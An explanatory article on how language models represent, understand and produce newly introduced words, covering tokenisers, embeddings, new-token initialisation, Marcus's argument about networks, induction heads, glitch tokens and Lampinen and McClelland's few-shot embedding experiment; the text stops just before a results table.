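# How language models learn a new word from a few examples, and whether they can then say it as well as understand it

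## How a language model represents a word, and what using a new one requires

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them little by little, over an enormous amount of text, to make the continuation that actually came next more probable. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, but people keep coining words, naming products, and giving old words senses that the training text did not contain.

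A word is new to a language model if the model did not learn its meaning in training, however the word is spelled. Experimenters often invent a nonce word, such as "dax", so that no model can already know it. They show the model the word in a sentence, a definition or a picture (each showing is called an exposure), then test what the model can do with it.

A model can learn input use of a new word without output use, or output use without input use. Input use means drawing the right conclusions from the word when it appears in the text. For example, if a prompt explains that a dax is a flat-bottomed boat, a model with input use will answer that a dax floats. Output use means producing the word where its meaning fits, with no cue that supplies the spelling. A model with output use will answer "a dax" when asked what to call a flat-bottomed boat. Repeating the word is much easier, because a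 model can copy "dax" from the request without knowing what it means, although models fail to copy some untrained tokens. When the definition is still in the prompt, a model can also copy the word from there, so a test of output use has to force a choice, for instance between two new words of which only one fits.

Children, too, usually understand a word before they say it, and they need very few exposures to start learning it. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett (1978) had a teacher ask three- and four-year-olds for the "chromium" tray, meaning an olive-green one. Many of the children kept partial knowledge of the word after one or two such encounters, which psychologists call fast mapping.

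### Tokens

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokeniser first converts the text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its position in that list. In an example from the textbook chapter *Transformers*, "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

In the mid-2010s the entries on the list were often whole words. Translation systems typically had room for 30,000 to 50,000 of them, according to *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), and replaced every other word with the same "unknown" symbol. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a list of the 30,000 most frequent words left out 2.9% of the words in the training text. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) prints a French translation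 from such a system that begins with "Le", "de" and "à", each followed by the unknown symbol. The model could not use a new word as input, because it could not tell one unknown word from another, or as output, because it could produce only the symbol. Since the symbol stood for all the rare words, it was very frequent in training, and the survey reports that systems often produced it when a word on the list would have been more suitable.

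*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* proposed handling rare words with byte-pair encoding, which most current models still use. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. For example, "n" and "e" become "ne", and then "ne" and "w" become "new". Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into pieces. Current versions usually start from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so they can represent any string. Vocabularies now range from about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

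"Out-of-vocabulary" therefore now means only that a word has no token of its own. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), for example, represents "Frodo" as "F", "ro" and "do", as Hewitt (2021) shows in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*. Any model can also represent "dax" with smaller tokens, but it lacks the word's meaning, and the pieces seldom supply it. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "palatable", which a tokeniser may split into "pal", "at" and "able".

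For words that occurred in training, the network puts the pieces back together internally. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) traced this process in Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. In the first two layers, the position of the last piece gathers information from the pieces before it, and somewhat later layers add a stored representation of the whole word. To check this, the researchers inserted the internal vector from the last piece into a request to repeat a word twice, and looked at whether the model produced the full spelling. It did for about 77% of the words that the tokeniser splits. For the other 23%, no layer's vector produced the full spelling. The test covers only repetition, so it doesn't measure whether the model can use a word in its own output, but it does indicate that a model holds entries for many words beyond its official vocabulary.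 It has no such entry for a word coined after training.

### Embeddings, logits and softmax

Every token has an input embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them) that represents the token when the model reads it. The model looks this vector up in a table, where token 4000 has row 4000. The network's layers then update the vectors and pass information from earlier positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position, called the internal state *h*.

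For that prediction each token has a second vector, its output embedding. The model multiplies *h* and the output embedding number by number and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is the token's score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

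$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_w)}{\sum_{v} \exp(h \cdot e_v)}$$

Here $e_w$ is the output embedding of word *w*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

In a toy model with two-number vectors, *h* is (2, 1), and the output embeddings are (1, 1) for "apple" and (−1, 0) for "run". The logits are 3 and −2, their exponentials are 20.09 and 0.14, and "apple" gets more than 99% of the probability. If a new word is added with the output embedding (0, 0), its logit is 0, the exponential is 1, and its probability is 1 / (20.09 + 0.14 + 1), or about 0.05. If its output embedding is (1, 0.8) instead, the logit is 2.8, the exponential is 16.44, and the probability is about 0.45, close to the 0.55 for "apple".

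Neither figure is calculated directly from the new word's input embedding, which enters the computation only when the word already appears in the text, where it helps to shape *h*. A model could therefore have an excellent input embedding for a new word and answer every question about it correctly, yet still have almost no chance of producing it. Experiments can measure how much each vector contributes.

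A word split into several pieces has no output embedding of its own, so the model has to pick the pieces one after another. The probability of the word is the product of the probabilities of those choices. If the first piece has a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8, the word has a probability of 0.4. In a perfect model, splitting a word would make no difference, because the product would equal the probability of the whole. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference in real models by comparing strings that had just made it into the vocabulary with otherwise similar strings that had just missed. Having its own token made a string up to 17 times more probable in models with under 100 million parameters, and about 2.7 times more probable at 850 million. The effect was weaker in the largest model tested, and current models are far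 larger, so it may be slight in a leading model. Still, a model can use a split word poorly in its output for reasons other than not knowing what the word means.

### The starting vector of a new token

Engineers can also give a new word its own token by adding a row to each table of vectors. The new rows need starting values, and setting them to zero can make the model almost never predict the word or almost always predict it, depending on the existing logits. The new word's logit is then 0 in every context, so its probability is 1 / (Z + 1), where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the existing tokens' logits. Suppose there are 100,000 existing tokens. If their logits are all 0, the new word's probability is one in 100,001. If one of those logits is 15 instead, the probability falls below one in three million. But if they are all around −20, Z is only about 0.0002 and the new word gets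 99.98% of the probability. Training does not rule out such low logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 20 from all of them leaves the old model's predictions unchanged.

This happened when Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to the smallest version of GPT-2 as single tokens, with tiny random numbers as their vectors. When he had the model continue a sentence about why dogs are great, it produced only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". GPT-2 large did not have the problem. A high probability for a new word is therefore not evidence that the model can use the word in its output until someone has checked that the probability is low where the word does not belong.

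His remedy is to start the new token at the mean of all existing embeddings, which makes its logit the mean of all the existing logits. The exponential of a mean never exceeds the mean of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), so with *n* existing tokens the new token's probability cannot exceed 1 / (*n* + 1). In the toy model, the mean of "apple" and "run" is (0, 0.5), which gives the new word a probability of about 0.08, below the limit of one third. With 100,000 existing tokens, the limit is about one in 100,000. The widely used Hugging Face Transformers library now does this by default, with a little random variation, as Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Initialization Loss*.

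Starting a new word's embedding at the mean of the whole vocabulary is safe, but that mean carries no information about the particular word. A common alternative is the mean of the word's own pieces, so that "Frodo" starts at the average of "F", "ro" and "do". This is safe in a weaker sense, because the new logit is the average of the pieces' logits and so can never exceed the highest of them and displace the model's first choice. But it may not make the model predict the word in the right places. The output embedding of "do", for example, has to score highly after "F" and "ro", where the word "Frodo" should not begin.

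Starting a new token's vector at the mean of its pieces helps on the input side. Dobler and colleagues gave eight models new single tokens for frequent biomedical terms and tested them on medical benchmarks, which require a model to read the terms. The models averaged 66.5 with the original spelling in pieces, 60.8 with single tokens that started at the mean of their pieces, and 57.5 with single tokens that started at random vectors drawn around the mean of the vocabulary. Averaging the pieces recovers about a third of the 9 points lost with random vectors.

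Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA studied both the input and output tables. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens to a 30-billion-parameter model and compared more than 20 starting rules by how quickly the model then trained. Starting a new token at the average of its pieces worked better than starting it at the average of the vocabulary, but the best rule differed between the tables. For input embeddings, it was a plain average rescaled to the usual length of Hindi vectors. For output embeddings, it was an average that gave longer pieces more weight. Together, these rules reached the default's validation loss (its prediction error on text held out from training) in less than a sixth of the training steps. Those steps still involved billions of tokens of Hindi, far more than a few examples. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, likewise call the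 mean of the pieces only a sensible starting point. Their model lost 5.8 points across a set of benchmarks when they swapped in the larger vocabulary, and recovering 4.8 of them took training on 600 billion tokens.

### One vector or two

Some models use the same vector for a token's input and output embeddings, which are then called tied. Separate embeddings are called untied. Smith and colleagues point out that in a tied model, setting a token's row in the shared table determines both how the model represents the token as input and how it scores the token for output.

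Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended tying because it made the models of the time smaller and better at prediction. They also worked out how a single training step changes each vector when the tables are separate. The step changes only one input vector, that of the word the model has just read, but it changes every output vector. The output vector of the correct next word moves towards *h*, and all the others move away from *h*, each in proportion to the probability the model gave its word. Suppose the zero-vector word of the toy example is the correct next word. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 (the factor that sets the size of the change) takes its output embedding from (0, 0) to about (0.95, 0.48), and if the other vectors stay fixed, its probability in that context rises from 0.05 to 0.35. A single exposure can therefore make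 a word much more likely, provided that the word appears as something to predict. The gain carries over to other sentences to the extent that their internal states point in a similar direction.

The output side dominates a shared table because it changes at every step. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. After a linear mapping aligned the tables, the tied vectors had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied output embeddings and 0.53 to the untied input embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. The two versions had somewhat different training data, which weakens the comparison. However, increasing the input side's share of the updates during training reduced the bias toward the output side, as expected under this explanation.

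According to Lopardo and colleagues, tying is no longer the more common choice among models with many billions of parameters, although the textbook chapter *Transformers* still describes it that way. They note that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 are untied, and that the Qwen3 family ties its models up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. In untied models, improving a new word's input embedding doesn't change its output embedding. A token can even be input-only. Dobler and colleagues note that engineers may leave such a token out of the output table, or set its output embedding to zeros where the software expects a row. These options are not equivalent, because a row of zeros gives the token a logit of 0, which in a model like the smallest GPT-2 would make it hard to keep the model from producing the word.

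### Where the meaning can be stored

The vectors are only one of the places where a new word's meaning can go.

| Place | What changes in the model | How long the word lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing; the model works from the examples in front of it (in-context learning) | As long as the examples stay in the prompt |
| The word's own vectors | Its input embedding, its output embedding or both; the rest of the model is frozen | For good |
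| All the model's weights | Potentially every parameter, through further training (fine-tuning) | For good, with possible side effects on other words |

Producing a new word requires something different in each case. A word explained in the prompt is usually represented only by the pieces that spell it, and the output embeddings of those pieces are fixed. The explanation therefore has to move *h* towards the first piece at the right moment, and then towards the next. If the word has its own vectors in a frozen model, its output embedding has to match the internal states that the model already forms where the word would fit. Fine-tuning can bring the internal states and the output embedding closer to each other, but it risks changing much else in the model.

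## Can a network say a word it was never trained to say?

Neural networks had trouble producing new words before today's language models existed. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the networks then popular in his field could not even learn to repeat a new word. He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a ...". People tend to answer "blicket", but the network predicted "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word strongly in others. A network could pass this test without knowing what a blicket is, because it only has to produce the word.

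### Marcus's argument

The network had 13 output units, one for each word. Each output unit held a number between 0 and 1 that measured how strongly the network predicted its word. The network computed this number from 40 hidden units, which correspond to the internal state *h* of a language model. Each output unit had its own 40 weights for this computation, which correspond to the word's output embedding.

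At each step of training, the unit for the word that actually came next has a target of 1, and every other output unit has a target of 0. The learning rule then changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta \,(t - a)\, a(1 - a)\, x$$

where *t* is the target, *a* is the output unit's current value, *x* is the value of the hidden unit at the other end of the connection, and η is the learning rate. If *a* is 0.5, *x* is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.01 when the target is 1 and falls by 0.01 when the target is 0.

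This formula doesn't refer to any other output unit, a property Marcus calls output independence. When the network learns to complete "a rose is a" with "rose", the weights into the "rose" unit change to switch it on. The "blicket" unit gets a target of 0 in the same step, so if its weights change at all, "blicket" becomes less likely. Even after practising on 999 words this way, the network would still fail on the thousandth.

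Each word also has its own input unit, which stays at 0 while the word is absent, and training does not change the weights leading out of a unit at 0. If "blicket" never appears in training, the weights from its input unit therefore keep their random starting values.

Even after Marcus added training sentences that used "blicket" in other contexts, such as "the bee sniffs the blicket", the network failed to complete "a blicket is a". Those sentences trained the "blicket" output unit to switch on, but only in the internal states that follow "sniffs the".

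*Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a version with binary digits. The inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 are each paired with an identical output, and the task is to say what output goes with 1111. Adults whom Marcus asked about a similar series consistently repeated the input. But a network he had trained on ten-digit strings of this kind, where every output ended in 0, produced nine ones and a zero when given ten ones. Marcus granted that this is a perfectly reasonable conclusion from the examples, though not the one people draw.

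Marcus was arguing against eliminative connectionism, the view that networks can explain thought without rules that operate on variables, such as "an X is an X". He claimed that this kind of training does not find suitable weights for the blicket sentence, even though such weights exist and someone could set them by hand. His argument assumes that each word has its own output unit, that each unit's weights are adjusted only in response to that unit's errors, and that the network has no other way to carry a word from the input to the output. Each reply drops at least one of these assumptions. Another solution, used by the training method Minnow, is to use the same placeholder token for every new word in turn, so that the token's output embedding gets trained.

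### Predicting a vector or pointing to a position

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, agreed that networks with one unit per word cannot generalise in this way, and added their own mathematical argument. But they pointed out that networks no longer have to represent words like that, and instead gave each item a vector of random numbers. All the numbers in such a vector are normally nonzero, so the weights attached to them get trained whichever items appear.

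They also replaced the output units. Their network predicts a vector, and its answer is the item, old or new, whose vector is closest to that prediction. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the correct item's vector. Unlike training with softmax, this does nothing to make the absent items less likely.

The researchers trained a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, to produce sequences of the form ABA: one item, a different item, then the first item again. They trained it on all 380 such sequences that can be made from 20 items, then started it with an item from a separate set of 26. It had to continue with any other item, return to the first one, and stop. The network became nearly perfect on its training sequences very quickly, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats, to learn to do this with items it had not been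 trained on.

Marcus had anticipated this kind of reply, objecting that a network with overlapping representations cannot predict two words at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. If the correct answer is "Arthur and Victoria", the network has to switch on all four units, the same four it would use for "Penny and Mike". The ABA task does not settle this, because any item that differs from the first counts as a correct second item. Current language models largely avoid the problem by scoring every token separately, but that again requires a trained output embedding.

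Pointer mechanisms avoid the vocabulary altogether. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, had a network compute a probability for each position in its input and output whatever stood at the chosen position. A visual model has used pointing to name objects, too. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, combined pointing with ordinary prediction in a system that summarises articles:

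$$p(w) = g\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1 - g) \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a_i$$

Here *g* is the probability of choosing from the vocabulary, and $a_i$ is the share of attention on position *i*. The sum covers every position where the word *w* occurs. Since "blicket" is not in the vocabulary, its first term is 0. But if *g* is 0.2 and the position of "blicket" gets 0.9 of the attention, the word has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

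Marcus would hardly have counted this as a refutation. The copying works for any word because engineers built it in. He had already discussed a simple network that connects input directly to output, and he thought it merely implemented a computer's copy instruction, the sort of machinery he believed a learner needs from the start.

### Induction heads

Current language models have no separate pointer. A tokeniser might split "blicket" into "bl", "ick" and "et". Each piece has been the correct next token many times in training, so each has a trained output embedding. By Marcus's reasoning, the model also needs a way of copying that works the same way for all tokens, because practice with a word in one kind of sentence did not carry over to another.

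Attention heads provide it. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and its weights are the same for every position and token. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a copying circuit made of two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "a blicket is a bl":

1. In the earlier layer, a head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "ick" now holds a record of "bl".
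2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "bl", with these records. It finds the match at "ick", copies information about "ick" to the current position, and so raises the logit of "ick".

Once the model has produced "ick", the same two steps lead to "et". The circuit can do this even if the word "blicket" never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads can repeat arbitrary sequences.

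The network learns this circuit during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified transformer, the time until the circuit appeared grew with the square of the context length. The circuit gives some support to both sides of the old debate. The network learns from data to copy, as Marcus's opponents hoped, but it does so with a mechanism that treats all tokens alike by design, much like an operation on variables.

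*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose pattern they could learn only from the prompt. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

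The circuit is better at finishing a word than at starting one. In "a blicket is a", it can also find the first piece, "bl", because "bl" followed the only earlier "a". In a longer text, as the same paper notes, many different tokens follow "a" and "the", so the previous token is little help in predicting the next word.

### Tokens that models cannot repeat

The circuit still relies on the output embedding of the token it copies, so Marcus's problem returns whenever a token is in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in training. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the token includes the space), and it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They ran all 50,257 tokens through a version of GPT-3 and gave the suspicious ones to ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite",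 which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words.

Readers' comments on the post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* offer a likely explanation. Several of the strings are usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The names were probably common in the text used to build the tokeniser's vocabulary, but developers then left most of the forum's comments out of the model's training text. One reader did eventually get ChatGPT to produce " Skydragon", another of the problem tokens.

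Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out how to find such tokens from the embeddings. A token that never occurs in training is never the correct next token, so every step pushes its output embedding away from *h*. All such tokens get similar pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction. The researchers average the output embeddings of tokens that are known to be unused into a reference vector *u*, then calculate the cosine distance of every other output embedding *e* from it:

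$$1 - \frac{e \cdot u}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}$$

A distance near 0 means that the token was probably hardly trained. In untied models, an input embedding close to zero is a simpler sign. Many training procedures shrink all weights slightly at each step, and if a token never occurs, nothing else changes its input embedding, so it shrinks towards zero.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

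| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Apart from vocabulary size, the main cause seems to be a mismatch between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokeniser, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build that tokeniser. Similarly, GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

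A token can also get plenty of training as input and almost none as output. In Jamba, a model from AI21, the marker that opens a text had clearly appeared in training, yet in these tests the model never gave it a probability above about one in 100 million.

*GlitchMiner* (2024) detects such tokens by the uncertainty of the model's predictions, which is higher for them than for normal tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) reports far fewer such tokens with a tokeniser that fills the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word units instead of more pieces of words.

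The problem persists. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, to repeat every token in their vocabularies, and the models failed on between 7% and 10% of them. These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because *GlitchPatch* counted any departure from the exact string as a failure, however probable the right answer was.

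Tang and colleagues then left the models unchanged and replaced each failing token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 82% of the repetition failures on average, so the models could mostly produce the string, but not through that particular token. Respelling the input can also help a model understand a word. For example, one model described "fortawesome", a single poorly trained token, as a game about building forts, but correctly described a library of icons when it received the same letters as ordinary tokens. It is therefore often safer to spell a nonce word with familiar tokens than to add a new token whose vectors have had little training.

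### Copying a word and choosing it

Copying supplies a word's form but not the knowledge of when the word fits. The basic induction circuit predicts "ick" after "bl" because "ick" followed "bl" earlier in the text, whether the text defined a blicket as a boat or as a bird. Suppose a prompt explains that a blicket is a flat-bottomed boat and a dax is a tall hat, then asks what to call something that a magician wears on their head. Both words are available to copy, so to answer "dax", the model has to connect the question with the right definition before it produces the first piece of the word. A test of whether a model can use a new word in its output has to rephrase the definition, because if the question repeated "tall hat", the model could answer by matching the wording.

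Induction heads may also contribute to this harder step. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. But they can only use what is in the context, so they can't help once the definition is no longer in the prompt.

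## Training only the new word's vectors: the 2017 experiment of Lampinen and McClelland

Training only a new word's vectors is the smallest lasting change that can teach a model the word. Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-shot and Few-shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, did this in a small language model with separate input and output embeddings. They also trained each of the two vectors alone to see how much it contributed.

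### Building one vector from the surrounding words

Competing methods at the time used static vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors based on which words occur near each other.

The simplest way to get a static vector for a new word is to average the vectors of the words around it. Lazaridou, Marelli and Baroni (2017), in *Multimodal word meaning induction from minimal exposure to natural text*, tested this idea on "chimeras", invented words that mix two related things. "Valtuor", for example, replaced "cucumber" or "celery" in ordinary sentences. If *C* is the set of sentences and |*c*| the number of other words in sentence *c*, the new word's vector is

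$$u = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{w \in c} v_w$$

Averaging ignores word order. It also has a subtler flaw, which Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018), in *A La Carte Embedding*, set out to correct. All word vectors have large components in a few common directions, and adding them up amplifies these at the expense of the directions that distinguish one word from another. The researchers therefore multiply the average by a matrix *A*, which they fit on words that already have good vectors:

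$$A = \arg\min_{A} \sum_{w} \lVert v_w - A u_w \rVert^2, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = A\, u_{\text{new}}$$

For each known word *w*, the fit compares the real vector $v_w$ with the vector that the matrix predicts from $u_w$, the average of the word's contexts. The same matrix then works for any new word, even one with a single example.

Herbelot and Baroni (2017), in *High-risk learning*, started from the sum of the surrounding vectors and then resumed word2vec's usual training, in which a word's vector learns to predict its neighbours. Their system, Nonce2Vec, updates only the new word's vector *v*:

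$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha_t \nabla_v L, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *L* is the prediction error, and *t* is the number of training steps on the new word so far. The learning rate starts at 1, which is 40 times word2vec's usual value, so that a few examples can move the vector a long way. With λ at 1/70, the rate falls to the usual value after about 260 steps.

To test the system, Herbelot and Baroni took the opening sentences of 300 Wikipedia articles, such as the definition of insulin, and treated the defined word as unknown. They ranked all 259,376 words in the vocabulary by how close their vectors were to the new word's vector, and looked up the rank of the word's original vector. Khodak and colleagues ran the same test and also compared the methods on the chimeras. The score on the chimeras is the correlation with people's similarity ratings.

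| Method | Median rank after one definition | Correlation after 2 sentences | Correlation after 6 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word2vec training | 111,012 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average, leaving out function words | 861 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Nonce2Vec | 623 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| A la carte | 165.5 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The more elaborate methods clearly beat the average on definitions, but not on ordinary sentences, which often reveal little about the word. All of them produce one vector, with no separate output embedding. The tests compare that vector with other vectors, so they don't measure how well it works as an input or output embedding.

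### Freezing everything except the new word

Lampinen and McClelland argued that a trained language model has already learned a great deal about grammar and meaning that averaging leaves unused. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can use this knowledge even when the model is frozen, because it uses all the frozen weights to calculate how a small change in each number of the new word's vectors would affect the prediction error. David Rumelhart and Peter Todd had used the same approach in 1993 to teach a simple network about a new input.

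The model was a recurrent network with two layers of 1,500 units. Its training text came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of just over 40,000 newspaper sentences. Lampinen and McClelland chose words that occur exactly 20 times in the collection. For each word, they removed the sentences containing it and trained the model on the rest. They then used ten of the removed sentences to teach the word and kept the other ten for testing. They made 100 runs per word, ten with one teaching sentence, ten with two, and so on up to all ten.

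The researchers trained only the new word's input embedding, output embedding, and bias (a single number added to the word's logit in every context). Each started at the average of the corresponding values for the other words in the teaching sentences. The researchers then made 100 passes over the sentences with a learning rate of 0.01 and a small penalty that kept the vectors from growing too long.

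They measured success by perplexity, which summarises how well a model predicts a text of *N* words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i)\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

On the first four words ("bonuses", "explained", "marketers" and "strategist"), training from the average worked better than using the average without training. It also worked better than training from a vector of zeros or from the vector of a token that the model had learned never to produce. The starting point mattered a lot when training on one sentence and very little when training on ten.

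For three of the four words, the method even beat a model that had seen the ten teaching sentences during its ordinary training. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because every test sentence contains the new word, so a model that predicts the word too often in all contexts will score well.

### Harm to other text, and replay

Lampinen and McClelland therefore repeated the experiment with "borrow", "cowboys", "immune" and "rice", and also measured perplexity on the Treebank's general test text. The perplexity rose by up to 1% after training on ten sentences.

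Since the rest of the model is frozen, the new word can do harm only by taking probability from other words. If it takes a share *q* at some position, every other word there keeps 1 − *q* of its former probability. A 1% rise in perplexity therefore means that the new word took about 1% of the probability on average, assuming it had almost none before. A model writing ordinary text at that rate would use the word about once every five 20-word sentences. In the original text, it occurs in fewer than one sentence in 2,000.

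Lampinen and McClelland remedied this with replay, which means mixing old training material in with the new. They added 100 randomly chosen sentences without the new word, so that training penalised the model for giving the word probability where it did not belong. With replay, perplexity on general text rose by at most 0.06%. Perplexity on sentences containing the new word still fell by up to 33%, about 10 percentage points more than with averaging alone.

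So freezing a model does not fully protect its other output. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a later variant of the method as guaranteeing identical output when nobody uses the new word. That guarantee holds only if the model cannot produce the word when nobody has used it.

A larger run, with replay, covered 100 words. The researchers trained one model without any of them, then taught it each word from ten sentences. Training the new word's vectors reduced perplexity on the test sentences by 11 percentage points more than averaging did, a 64% larger improvement. These figures imply average reductions of about 28% with training and 17% with averaging. Averaging was not better for any of the 100 words. The results did not differ significantly from those of a model whose ordinary training had included all the words, although here too every test sentence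 contained the new word.

### Training each embedding alone

Lampinen and McClelland also compared training only the input embedding, only the output embedding with its bias, and both. After one sentence, training the input embedding alone barely helped, and training both worked about as well as training the output embedding alone. After ten sentences, training the input embedding helped, both alone and in combination, but much less than training the output embedding. They ran this comparison before introducing replay and did not expect replay to change the pattern.

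By this measure, the model had mostly learned when to say the word, not what to predict after reading it. Children usually do the reverse and understand a word before they can say it. But the measure is biased towards the output embedding, because the two embeddings affect different predictions.

The output embedding changes the prediction of the new word itself, which has a lot of room to improve. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains the word once, and training raises the natural logarithm of its probability there from −14.2 to −6.2. The average log probability per word rises by 8/20, or 0.4, and perplexity falls by 33%, even if no other prediction changes.

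The input embedding can affect only the model's predictions of the words that come after the new one. Suppose a later verb could be singular or plural, and the model gives each form half of the verb's probability. If reading the new word makes the model certain of the right form, that form's probability doubles. This adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, which lowers the perplexity of a 20-word sentence by only 3.4%. If the new word comes at the end of the sentence, the input embedding can hardly help. A model could therefore understand a word quite well without much change in perplexity.

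Lampinen and McClelland's explanations were partly similar. They pointed out that the other words in a sentence already convey much of what the new word would reveal about its context. After "the farmers harvested the", for instance, a model can expect words about crops whether or not it understands "rice". This fits the arithmetic above, and the gain may be small because the input embedding had little left to contribute.

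Lampinen and McClelland also suggested that presenting sentences in isolation held the model back. In ordinary training the network reads whole articles, so a new word can help it predict later sentences. Isolation removes that benefit, but, as they noted, it also removes the earlier sentences that would help the model predict the new word. It may therefore have made all the learning harder without explaining much of the difference between the embeddings. They did not add the surrounding sentences to test this.

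A third suggestion was that the frozen layers might not carry information from a new input embedding well, because they had never adapted to it. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, provide evidence that this is not a general obstacle. They trained a similar recurrent network on French text and then added new nouns, starting each at the average of the vectors for a masculine and a feminine noun, such as "bracelet" and "bague" (ring). With the hidden layers frozen, they made a single training step on a sentence such as "je vois l'[noun] noire" ("I see the black [noun]"), in which only the adjective's ending shows that the noun is feminine.

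Because the adjective comes after the noun, the network had to learn the gender from reading the noun and predicting what follows. In the test, it had to choose between "lequel" and "laquelle", the masculine and feminine forms of "which", after the noun. It chose correctly 94.3% of the time for feminine nouns and 94.9% for masculine ones. One sentence was therefore enough for the network to use the gender when reading the noun, even with its layers frozen. This experiment differs from the 2017 one because the network used the same vectors for input and output, the training step could also change other words' vectors, and the starting average already gave the noun a rough meaning. Gender is also much simpler than meaning.

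The input embedding may also have been weak because both embeddings had the same learning rate. The error reaches the output embedding directly, but reaches the input embedding only after passing back through two layers. An imbalance like the one Lopardo and colleagues found in shared tables could have left the input embedding undertrained after 100 passes. A run with a higher learning rate for the input embedding would have tested this.

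### How likely the word became

Perplexity combines all predictions, so Lampinen and McClelland also measured the new word's own probability, both where it was the correct next word and where it was not, at other positions in its test sentences and in an unrelated article. The table gives the average natural logarithm of this probability, and the probability it converts to, for the second set of four words after ten teaching sentences with replay.

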